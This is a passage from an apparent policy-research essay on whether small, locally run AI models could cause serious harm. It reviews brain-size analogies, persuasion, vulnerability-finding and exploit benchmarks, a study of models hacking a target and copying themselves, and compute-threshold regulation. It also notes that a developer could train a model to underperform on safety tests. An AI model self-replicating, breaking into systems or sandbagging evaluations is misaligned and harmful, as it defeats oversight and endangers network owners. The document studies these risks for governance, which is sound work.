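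Extinct humans are a more relevant case because they made things. In 2003, archaeologists on the Indonesian island of Flores found a skeleton of *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a meter tall. Its brain was about 420 cubic centimeters, close to the size of a chimpanzee's and less than a third of the size of ours. The same cave contained stone tools and apparently butchered animal bones. If *Homo floresiensis* made the tools, an ape-sized brain was enough to make stone tools, which no wild ape is known to do.

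Some researchers argued instead that modern humans had made the tools, or that the skeleton belonged to a modern human with a growth disorder. Later dating made the first explanation less likely. The bones are at least 60,000 years old and some of the tools are far older, while the first clear signs of modern humans in the cave date from about 46,000 years ago. *Homo floresiensis* is the most likely maker of most of the tools, though nobody can be sure. However, making stone tools requires far less capability than causing a catastrophe.

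### Brain size and test scores in people

Comparing people avoids many of these problems, because they all have the same basic brain design and can take the same tests. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people that measured brain volume with scans and intelligence with standard tests. The correlation between volume and IQ was 0.24. Earlier reviews of fewer studies had found correlations between 0.24 and 0.33, and one argued that it would be about 0.4 if researchers used the best tests. Pietschnig and colleagues tried many reasonable ways to select and analyze the data, and three quarters of the results were no higher than 0.26. They also found signs that studies with weak results were less likely to be published, so the true correlation may be somewhat lower.

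A correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ means that differences in volume are associated with about 6% of the variation in IQ. Of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain will have the higher IQ about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The standard deviation of IQ scores, which measures how widely they spread, is 15 points, and it would still be about 14.6 among people with brains of the same size. The correlation also does not prove that extra volume raises intelligence, since good health or nutrition in childhood could increase both. Men have larger brains than women on average, but there is no consistent difference in their IQ scores.

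The weak link between brain size and intelligence among people doesn't rule out a stronger one between species. Most adults' brains are within about 20% of the average size, so other differences between people can easily hide the effect of volume. Animal brains vary in size more than a thousandfold, which could matter a great deal. Similarly, differences in training can easily outweigh a 20% difference in parameter count between two AI models, but they may not outweigh a 40-fold difference.

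### From neurons to parameters

Even a precise law relating brain size to intelligence in animals would have to be converted from neurons to parameters before it could set a minimum size for AI. A parameter is more like a synapse than a neuron, because parameters and synapses both determine how strongly one unit affects another. Biologists compare neurons mainly because they are easier to count than synapses. A human brain has more than 1,000 synapses per neuron, and the number varies greatly between types of neuron. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* lists other things that affect how much information a brain can process, including the distance between neurons and the speed of the signals along them.

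Animals also need neurons to control muscles, process input from the senses and keep the body running, which a language model doesn't have to do. But general-purpose models have to cover many things that someone planning an attack wouldn't need, such as poetry, celebrities and dozens of languages. So we can't use an animal's neuron count or a general model's parameter count to work out how many parameters a system would need for one dangerous job.

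The blog post *The UnReasonable Effectiveness of small LLMs* attempts a conversion anyway. It pairs three AI models with parts of the brain that supposedly do the same work:

| Task | Brain region | Neurons | AI model | Parameters | Parameters per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Primary auditory cortex | 100 million | Parakeet | 600 million | 6 |
| Speaking | Broca's area | 100 million | Kokoro | 82 million | 0.8 |
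| Seeing | Primary visual cortex | 140 million | SAM2 | 224 million | 1.6 |

The post then applies these ratios to the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain important for planning and reasoning. It puts this region at 1.3 billion neurons, so by the same ratios a machine for reasoning should need 1.04 to 7.8 billion parameters. The post treats this as a match with its claim that small language models work best at 12 to 14 billion parameters. It calls the comparison speculative and offers it only as a rough check.

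Even by the post's own calculation, the numbers don't match, because 12 billion is well outside the range. This is hard to see from the summary at the top of the post, which gives the range as 1 to 13 billion. The sizes of popular models also depend on what fits on common graphics cards, so they don't show how many parameters reasoning needs. By late 2026, the leading compact models had 27 to 33 billion parameters.

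The ratios depend on the choice of models and brain regions. Parakeet turns speech into text, whereas the primary auditory cortex handles only an early stage of hearing, and a person taking dictation uses many other brain areas as well. OpenAI's Whisper does the same job as Parakeet and comes in versions from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, which would give ratios from 0.4 to 15.5 parameters per neuron. Reasoning also relies on memory, language and vision, so it isn't confined to the prefrontal cortex.

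Counting synapses would raise the estimate to at least 1.3 trillion parameters, assuming 1,000 synapses per neuron in the prefrontal cortex and one parameter per synapse. That is more than 160 times the top of the post's range, and it would make the reasoning machine far too big for a home computer. This calculation is no better founded than the post's.

The post's ratios also fail outside the three examples. They equate a chimpanzee's 28 billion neurons with 22 to 168 billion parameters, yet chimpanzees can't play chess, and a program with a 10-million-parameter network plays it better than any person. The number of parameters needed depends on the task and the method, so no single ratio of parameters to neurons could work for every task.

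### What people get from culture

Much of the gap between people and apes comes from what people learn from one another, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems that a few times more neurons can make an enormous difference. Bridges and colleagues give the example of splitting the atom, which nobody could do alone from scratch in a single lifetime. People who lived 50,000 years ago had brains as large as ours but no writing, metal or cities. Their descendants developed all of these, and eventually nuclear weapons, without larger brains.

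Brain size therefore doesn't determine what a person or animal can do. An AI model learns human culture from its training text, and a model with 27 billion parameters can train on the same text as one with a trillion, though it will remember fewer of the details. So a small model can also learn what a modern engineer knows that someone in the Stone Age didn't.

An animal can learn from human culture only if it already has some minimum ability. Bonobos have learned to communicate with printed symbols, but no ape has learned chemistry from a textbook, however much help it had. Larger brains may be part of the reason people can do this, along with language and a long childhood. Small AI models can already read a textbook and answer questions about it, so they have passed the point where apes get stuck. Apes provide no evidence about how much further these models can go.

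Animals with larger brains tend to be more capable, especially within a group of related species. But some animals match others with brains hundreds of times larger on particular tests, and some with very large brains are far less capable than humans. The overall trend is a reason to expect larger AI models to do better when their design and training are similar, but it doesn't give a parameter count below which a model must be safe. The animal evidence also doesn't show that a small model could be dangerous, because no animal with a much smaller brain than ours has ever done science or built complex machines. Humans are the only living species that does these things, so we can't tell how much of our large brain we need for them.

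## Tests of whether small models can do serious harm

Researchers have tested small models on harmful tasks, such as changing people's political views, finding flaws in software and breaking into test computers. These tests give more direct evidence about danger than animal brains and exam scores do. Few of the tasks would cause a catastrophe on their own, but some are steps toward one.

### Fraud and disinformation on home computers

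Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, used the scores of more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Each score was an average across six tests of reasoning, math, science and following instructions. In roughly the year to May 2025, the model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold, which is close to what the densing law predicts. However, Puri defined the size needed as the size that a quarter of the models that reached 35% were below, so many new small models could lower it even if the best ones hadn't improved. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned their models for the tests.

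Puri then estimated the computation needed to repeat four kinds of online crime or manipulation with models of up to 30 billion parameters. One was a 2015 scam in which people impersonating employees took more than $46 million from the networking company Ubiquiti. Another was a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 messages about the Brexit referendum in two weeks. The other two involved cloned voices and fake nude images. Puri measured the computation a V100, a data-center chip from 2017, uses to produce one email, image or spoken reply, and multiplied this by the size of each campaign. One V100 or one Apple desktop computer could handle a large part of the estimated range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars secondhand, would be enough for even the highest estimates.

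A rough calculation gives a similar answer. At 100 tokens each, 65,000 posts come to 6.5 million tokens. A model running on a gaming graphics card at 74 tokens a second would generate that many in about a day.

These figures measure how much computation a campaign needs, not whether it would succeed. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough. The scam simulation also assumes that the attackers already have access to company email accounts, and getting it is a large part of the attack. The fakes may well be convincing. In studies that Puri cites, people recognized fake faces from a network with under a billion parameters only about 60% of the time. They did no better with fake speech, some of it from networks with under 10 million parameters.

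The Ubiquiti scam cost less than a twentieth of the billion-dollar threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk, so a successful copy would be an ordinary crime by that standard.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to test, because researchers can ask people for their opinions before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models this way in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, using nearly 77,000 British adults and 707 political issues. Each model argued for an assigned position, and the researchers compared people's final opinions with those of a control group. Ten times as much training computation made a model only about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive.

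Tuning made a bigger difference. The researchers trained a second model to choose, from at least 12 possible replies, the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. Based on the researchers' trend, the same gain without this tuning would take more than 50 times as much training computation. But the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system was far from small. To run it on a gaming PC, someone would first have to train a small model to choose the replies.

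Small models can also persuade without this help. Puri reports that in an earlier study led by Hackenburg, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive than a human control group and matched many larger models. That study used single written messages instead of conversations.

The most persuasive models in the 2025 experiments made many factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Small models store fewer facts than large ones, but this may put them at little disadvantage in persuasion if their claims don't have to be true.

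Persuasion could help cause a catastrophe, for instance if a model talked someone into giving it access to a power station's computers. An experiment on political opinions doesn't test this, because people whose views shift 9 points on a policy question may still refuse to break their employer's security rules.

### Finding flaws in software

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. The model solved 73% of the expert-level hacking exercises set by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). No model could solve any of them a year earlier.

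A hacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, which is a way of using the flaw to do something the software should prevent. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Companies with access found many more flaws than before, but they had also started spending much more on looking for them.

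AISLE, a security company, soon reported that small open models could recognize some of the same flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that people often cited this as proof of much more than AISLE had claimed. The test didn't show that someone could ask a cheap open model to search a large body of code and get the results Mythos Preview got.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar ran a test closer to a real search. The target was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Mythos Preview had found. Using AISLE's software, the blogger had two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B, search about 50 files, or 20,000 lines of code. Each model fits on a gaming graphics card. Both missed the flaw at first. But when the blogger repeated the scan on the relevant file, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 runs, including five with a 4-bit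 version. gpt-oss upheld the finding in 11 of 14 repeated checks.

False alarms were a bigger problem. Gemma's first search reported 30 flaws, but only one was real, and it wasn't the one the blogger was looking for. An extra round of checking by the same model cut the 30 to 5. In separate trials, this check kept the FreeBSD flaw every time. Someone with a small model can therefore offset some of its unreliability by running it repeatedly and having it check its own work.

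This flaw was also one of the easier ones. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested three large models on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, and described the FreeBSD flaw as the most direct of its kind in the set. Even when the models received the right file, they found the intended flaw in only 6 of 54 attempts, and 4 of those 6 were the FreeBSD flaw. Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters, found none. This suggests that a small model with good software can beat a much larger one without it, although the comparison isn't a fair test of size because Kimi K2 was older than Gemma 4 and used different software.

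The best evidence about compact models comes from a broader test in October 2026. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compared 24 combinations of model and software on real code, counting only the problems that an outside check confirmed. On average over two runs, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 found 197 problems, about half of them security flaws. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found 214, and the best model, the large open model GLM-5.3, found 312. So a compact model can now find flaws nearly as well as a leading commercial one, but not all compact models can. Gemma 4 31B, which is slightly larger than Qwen3.8, found only 22.5.

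Even smaller models can help find security flaws in software. De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, used a model with about 4 billion parameters to rank suspicious pieces of code. Given a flawed piece and a harmless one, it would rate the flawed one higher 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the harmless piece was the corrected version of the same code, this fell to 56%. Yet the whole system searched more than 4,000 projects and led to 187 confirmed flaws. The researchers work for security companies, and their system needed ordinary software to choose where to look and people and stronger AI agents to check the results, so the 187 flaws are weak evidence of what the small model could do alone.

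### Building exploits

Models differ more in how well they build exploits than in how well they find flaws. On the 898 flaws in *ExploitGym* (2026), Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120, while the weaker models in the test managed fewer than 15 each. An exploit has to work from beginning to end, whereas one good guess among many may be enough to find a flaw.

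Large open models have caught up quickly, at least on some tests. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test based on flaws in a web browser's code. GLM-5.3, released in August, built complete exploits for browser flaws at close to Mythos Preview's rate, according to *SoK* (2026). These results show that a company without access to Mythos Preview could get close to it on one kind of task within four months, but not what a compact model can do, because both GLM models are far too large for a gaming card.

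### Breaking in and copying itself

Researchers have also tested whether models can break into another computer and start a copy of themselves there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) covers three small models from Alibaba. The table leaves out runs in which a model refused.

| Model | Total parameters | Took full control of the target | Started a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
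| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 58% | 33% |

A 122-billion-parameter model succeeded in 19% of its runs. The best compact model did better with less than a quarter of the parameters. The models in the first two rows have the same number of parameters but differ in how Alibaba trained them. Anyone who had tested only the older one might have concluded that 35 billion parameters were too few.

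This test comes closest to a loss of control, but it still falls short of one. The researchers told the models what to do and chose the target. Each compact model ran on a data-center chip. On a real network, the owner might notice a huge file arriving and a machine suddenly working at full power. A model acting on its own would also need a reason to spread, and would have to keep its copies running while people tried to remove them.

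AISI has tested longer attacks on simulated company networks. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated networks have no defenders, so a real attack would be harder. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model only four months older. The open models in this comparison were also very large. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a security researcher found that a small distilled model couldn't run a long search for flaws at all, although a large open model could.

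### Biology

The most worrying use of AI in biology would be to help someone make a weapon that spreads from person to person. Tests of expert knowledge measure part of this ability. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, specialists averaged 22% on questions about practical problems in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. Small models have since overtaken o3 on many general tests, but they may not have done so on this one, because its questions depend partly on details that few people write down, and small models have improved least at recalling obscure facts.

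Even a high score wouldn't show that a beginner could do the work with the model's help. Experiments fail for reasons that are hard to describe in text, and language models in 2025 were still far worse than experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. The only direct test is to have people attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. A result for one model may not hold for another, so a small model would need its own trial.

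Specialist models learn from biological data instead of ordinary text. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and led to a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, has only about 93 million parameters. In 2025, scientists used versions of Evo, a family of models that includes one with 7 billion parameters, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked.

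These models show that a small network can be highly capable in one part of biology, but not that it could produce a weapon. Evo's developers kept viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its original training data, and the scientists who made the designs work were experts with a laboratory. A beginner might be able to run the same model at home without being able to use its output.

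### When a home computer might match the hacking ability of April 2026

On general tests, the best models that can run on a gaming graphics card have trailed the best models of any size by about 6 to 12 months. If the lag is the same for hacking, they would match Mythos Preview's hacking ability between October 2026 and April 2027, a period that has already begun.

This estimate may be too early, because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. If compact models stay as far behind the trend as usual, reaching that level would take them another seven months, which moves the estimate to between May and November 2027. Epoch AI is 90% confident that Mythos Preview was between 3 and 13 months ahead, and that full range gives dates from January 2027 to May 2028.

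The rapid progress from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 suggests the earlier dates are more likely, though this evidence comes from one kind of exploit. In July, before GLM-5.3 came out, AISI warned that the shrinking gap between open and closed models didn't predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

Models that run on home computers may manage short attacks before long ones, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If a large model gets each step right 99% of the time, a small one 95%, and any mistake ruins the attack, the large model completes a 32-step attack about 72% of the time and the small one about 19%. Models can recover from some mistakes, so the real difference may be smaller. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on attacks with many steps, so a compact model could match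 Mythos Preview at finding flaws well before it could carry out a whole attack.

Long tasks also take a lot of computation. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by Lyptus Research, which measured how long a human would need for the hacking tasks a model can do. For GPT-5.3 Codex, this time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the model could use 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attack on its simulated networks. Writing that many at 74 tokens a second would take about 16 days, though a model reads many of its tokens, which is faster than writing them. A patient attacker could wait that long, but a defender might change the network in the meantime.

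Small models could also lag behind larger ones on work that needs a lot of knowledge, because their factual knowledge has more gaps. An attack on a power plant, for example, may depend on details of equipment that few people have discussed online. The model can look up some of these details, and its owner can train it on manuals, but only if the manuals are available.

The lag might also be shorter than the estimated 6 to 12 months for models with special training, because the estimate applies to general models. De Wachter and colleagues mention CT0-Micro, a model of about 4 billion parameters that its developer trained for cybersecurity. It solved 21% of the subtasks in a set of hacking exercises, compared with 8% for the model it was based on. The gain is large for such a small model, but the score is still low.

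The estimate is therefore only a rough guide to when defenders should be ready.

### Whether larger systems would protect us

By the time a home computer can run a model as capable as Mythos Preview, large companies will have much better models, which they could use to find and fix flaws first. Some of this is already happening. According to Epoch AI, 21 major organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May 2026 than their 2025 average, after some companies got access to Mythos Preview. De Wachter and colleagues describe a run in which an OpenAI model confirmed and wrote fixes for 948 flaws in Linux, for about $1,280 each.

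Attackers can't exploit a flaw once it has been fixed, however good their AI model is. Well-checked software may also eventually have few flaws left that such models can find. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with several AI tools, it found only one minor flaw. But hospitals, factories and power companies often keep equipment running for decades, and some of it never gets an update, so its flaws remain open to attack.

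The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies that the harm a system can do depends on its absolute ability, not on how it compares with the best system. A chess program rated 2900 will lose to one rated 3500 but still beat almost anyone who plays without a computer. Similarly, a small model that can break into an unprotected water plant can do so even if some company has a model ten times as capable.

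How much it helps for defenders to have a stronger model depends on the kind of harm. When a bank uses a strong model to monitor its own network, the relative ability of the attacker's and defender's models may decide the result. In biology, a stronger model may not help the defender much. Puri points out that using AI to design and release a biological weapon may be much easier than using it to make a vaccine and get it to a whole population. A better model could speed up the vaccine's design, but manufacturing the vaccine and giving it to people would still take time.

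The lead of the larger systems might also shrink. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare someone who always spends $1,000 on training with leading developers, whose spending starts at the same level and grows 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better chips, which give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make that computation go 2.8 times as far. A model's loss, or how badly it predicts text, follows the formula

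L = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is the effective amount of training computation. As C grows, the first term shrinks toward zero, so everyone's loss approaches 1.7. With these figures, the gap between the two reaches its maximum of about 0.20 after 3.3 years. It then falls to about 0.09 after 10 years and 0.01 after 20.

A tiny difference in loss can still mean a large difference in ability. A model that has learned arithmetic predicts only a few more words correctly than one that hasn't, because few words in ordinary text depend on arithmetic. The formula also assumes that models keep learning from the same kind of text. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain about models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, as the leading models increasingly do. They add that a slight advantage in skill can decide a contest.

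Their argument is also about budgets, and a fixed budget buys a larger model every year, but a gaming card can only hold models up to a certain size. Among real models, those that were cheap to use had been catching up with the best on an exam-style test. When they grouped models by parameter count, the gap between small models and the best seemed constant or growing, although they consider the data inconclusive.

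If the gap between small and large models narrows, defenders lose much of the advantage that is supposed to keep everyone safe. If it stays the same or widens, defenders keep that advantage, but small models still become more capable every year and, by Byrnes's argument, could do more harm to anyone the larger systems don't protect.

### Laws that count training computation

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it requires the developer of such a model to take on extra duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about a quarter of that, so most compact models fall below the threshold. As adopted in 2024, the Act also lets the European Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but someone first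 has to notice that the model is dangerous.

The threshold also becomes less effective over time. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a developer can match a model that took 10^25 operations with about 1.3 × 10^24 two years later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that distillation also lets developers get comparable abilities with much less computation, which may keep the new model below the threshold. The small model, which anyone can download, is then subject to few rules, even if the large model it was distilled from was subject to all of them.

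Lowering the threshold to 10^24 operations would cover the 27-billion-parameter model but not a 7-billion-parameter one trained on the same text. Each reduction would also affect more developers whose models are harmless, because training computation doesn't distinguish a model that is good at hacking from one that is good at translation.

Governments could instead try to restrict the computing power that people use to run models, but a limit low enough to stop a model from writing 65,000 posts of 100 tokens would also stop a lot of useful research and business. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 7-billion-parameter model would need roughly 9 × 10^16 operations to write the posts. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10^17 to 10^18, and training a system that recommends products takes up to 10^19. Puri compared the simulated campaigns with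 ordinary work like this and concluded that every ordinary task needed more computation than any of the campaigns. That seems too strong, because Puri's own estimate for screening a company's email for scams is at most 10^15 operations.

A training threshold can still be useful, because rules for the largest models give governments and companies some warning of what models run at home will later be able to do. Gundlach and colleagues call this warning period a "governance window". By AISI's figures for hacking, large open models catch up in 4 to 7 months, and small ones presumably take somewhat longer.

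Puri suggests testing models of every size for harmful abilities, but warns that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. Governments could also control access to the things an attacker needs besides a model. Someone with a design for a dangerous virus still needs a laboratory and materials, and a supplier can check who is buying them without knowing anything about the buyer's computer.

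## How an upper limit on small models could be measured

Lawmakers could safely exempt small models if someone showed that no model below a certain size can do a particular dangerous task. One successful model is enough to show that a size is sufficient, but a thousand failed models show only that their developers' methods didn't produce the ability. Chaitin's limit rules out a mathematical proof, so the best available evidence is a set of failures that would be surprising if a small model could do the task. The harder the testers tried, the more surprising those failures would be.

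### The 100-billion-parameter threshold

Researchers at Google seemed to have found a minimum size for step-by-step reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models eight math problems with step-by-step solutions, then a new one to solve. They tested models with 350 million to 540 billion parameters, and the examples helped only those with about 100 billion or more. Smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical" reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. Even tracking whether a coin was heads up after several people had flipped it or left it alone seemed to require about 100 billion parameters. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) repeated the figure in a list of abilities that appear only above a certain scale.

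Models with a few billion parameters have since overturned this threshold. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo that reasons at length before it answers. The model scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics exam, compared with 94.2% for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2. In programming contests from April and May 2026, 123 of its 128 submissions passed every test on the first try, one more than GPT-5.2's total.

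Wei and colleagues prompted existing models without training any, and they didn't claim that small models couldn't learn to reason. They suggested that later research look for ways to get reasoning from smaller models. Xu and colleagues did this by training Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model from 2024, on worked solutions from stronger models. They then rewarded it for correct answers, giving most weight to problems it solved about half the time. Anyone who had tested the base model in 2024 would have greatly underestimated what a model with 3 billion parameters could do.

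The model still scored much lower than Gemini 3 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test (70.2% against 91.9%). Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning with checkable answers needs few parameters, while broad knowledge needs many. A minimum size is therefore more plausible for tasks that depend on remembering a lot.

### Distilling into smaller and smaller students

One way to look for a limit is to take a large model that has an ability, distill it into students of, say, 30, 10, 3 and 1 billion parameters, and see where the ability disappears. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured loss, or how badly a model predicts text, instead of particular abilities. For ordinary training without a teacher, they used the formula

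L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ,

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. With unlimited text, the term with D vanishes, and the loss levels off at E + (A/N^α)^γ. This is a true size limit within the formula, and it is higher for smaller models. But the constants come from one network design and one collection of web text, and nobody knows how to convert a loss into an answer about whether a model can break into a network.

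Distillation doesn't lower this limit. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation helps when training is short, but that ordinary training matches or beats it given enough text and computation. A student that fails after a short distillation might therefore succeed after longer training. A better teacher can also produce a worse student, because its predictions are too hard for the student to imitate. Testers who used only the strongest available teacher could therefore set the limit too high.

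The student's design also matters. In *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained students of about 0.4 billion parameters and measured how many bits they needed to store each byte of new text. An ordinary student improved from 0.896 bits without a teacher to 0.871 with a medium-sized one, but worsened to 0.873 with the largest. The researchers then changed the network so that it used its final result for each token when processing the next, which added about 3% more parameters. This student improved to 0.851 bits and didn't worsen with the largest teacher. The ordinary student's decline was tiny, and the researchers don't claim it is statistically significant. But on a set of competition math problems, the ordinary student also gained little from larger teachers, while the redesigned one improved with each increase in teacher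 size.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) gives a clearer example with networks of about 1,000 parameters, trained to classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. A transformer of that size did not benefit from any teacher, which looks like a size limit. But an equally small network called L-GATr-slim, which has the symmetries of special relativity built into its design, did benefit. Even without a teacher, L-GATr-slim with 2,000 parameters did about as well as a transformer with 84,000, so a limit based on transformers alone would have been about 40 times too high.

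A small model can also fail because of its training examples. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) proves, for a simplified yes-or-no task, that a student model can learn something about its teacher only if the examples reveal it and the student can represent it. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compares student models before and after distillation and identifies tasks on which distillation made them worse. Without that comparison, a tester might mistake the damage from distillation for a limit on what a model of that size can do.

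### Cutting a general model down to one skill

A general model has many skills that a dangerous task doesn't require, so researchers could remove as much of the model as possible and see how small it gets before it loses the one skill they are studying. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried this with harmless skills. They started with a network that reads handwritten digits and has two layers of 1,200 neurons. They removed the neurons that mattered least for recognizing even digits, then retrained the rest. This consistently produced networks with fewer than 25 neurons that got 97% of the even digits right. Distillation and training from scratch couldn't do this reliably, so either method alone would have overestimated the size needed.

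The researchers also cut down Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, so that it only had to predict Python code. For a given size and amount of training text, this again worked better than distillation or training from scratch. After some retraining, though, models that had lost random parts did as well as models that had lost the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The skill doesn't seem to occupy its own set of neurons, so nobody can measure its size by counting them.

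Michaud and colleagues call the comparison tentative because their method of choosing parts was simple and they didn't adjust the training settings for each model size. They add that the prospects for narrow models depend on what general ability consists of. If it is a large collection of specialized mechanisms, someone could make a much smaller model by extracting only the few that a task requires. If it comes from a single general method, a narrow model as good as the general one may be hard to make.

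Another experiment by Michaud and colleagues shows that a network can fail for reasons unrelated to its size. Networks had to tell whether 16 particular digits in a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd or even number of 1s. Of 40 networks trained only on this task, none learned it. When the training also included four easier versions with four digits each, 27 of 40 networks learned the 16-digit task. A tester who used only the narrow training would have concluded that the networks were too small. The task is artificial, and Michaud and colleagues note that many specialized systems learn well from narrow data. But hacking and laboratory work also build on simpler skills, so testers could make the same mistake there.

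### Tuning small models for one task

Researchers can also train small models intensively on one task and compare them with the best general models. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) did this in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* for relation extraction, the task of identifying how two people, places or things in a sentence are related, such as a person and their employer. They tuned five models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters in 30 setups, using one gaming graphics card for about 600 hours in total. The scores below combine the share of relations a model found with the share of its answers that were right, and 1 is perfect.

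| Model | Preparation | Average score on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Tuned, two examples in the prompt | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Tuned, two examples in the prompt | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Tuned, no examples | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | Not tuned, no examples | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not tuned, no examples | 0.66 |

The test conditions favored the small models. The two frontier models weren't trained for the task and ran at their default settings, which for GPT-5.4 meant no extended reasoning. Answers also had to match the expected labels exactly, and the small models had been trained on those labels. Christou and Tsoumakas say the result doesn't mean small models are inherently stronger. Still, half a billion parameters were enough to reach 0.83 on these tests, and a Qwen model six times as large, tuned the same way, did no better.

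Two of the setups produced false failures, meaning low scores that had nothing to do with the number of parameters. In one, SmolLM3-3B scored zero because it wrote out reasoning instead of a label. Another version of the model, tuned and tested with two examples in its prompts, scored about 0.78. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.82 with examples but 0.28 without them, partly because it used labels from the wrong tests.

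### Tracking the best score at a fixed size

If the best score among models of a given size stops rising while many developers are still trying to improve it, size may be the obstacle. Small models' math scores show no sign of leveling off yet. On problems from HMMT 2025, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, SmolLM3-3B scored 26.0%. VibeThinker-1.5B, the subject of *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025), reached 50.4% with half the parameters, and VibeThinker-3B reached 89.3% in June 2026. Scores on this test can't rise much further, so they may level off before small models reach their limit.

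Broader abilities are improving too. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that beat two Qwen3 models with 30 and 32 billion on most of the paper's tests, including coding and tool use.

Recall of obscure facts has barely changed among models of a given size, and letting them reason before they answer adds only about 2 percentage points, according to Li. But a flat trend is good evidence of a limit only if developers have tried hard to improve recall, and they have had little reason to.

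### Counting the facts a task needs

For factual knowledge, researchers can calculate a minimum model size. They list the facts that a task requires and that the model can't work out, add up the bits needed to store them, and divide by the number of bits each parameter can hold. Li gives the example of the year an institution was founded. If there are about 500 possible years, recording the right one takes about 9 bits. A million such dates would take about 9 million bits, or about 4.5 million parameters at 2 bits each.

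This method is unlikely to rule out small models for any dangerous task. By Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements, a 27-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter can hold roughly the text of 30,000 technical books, and few tasks could require memorizing that much. The method also leaves out skills, and nobody can calculate the minimum model size that a skill requires.

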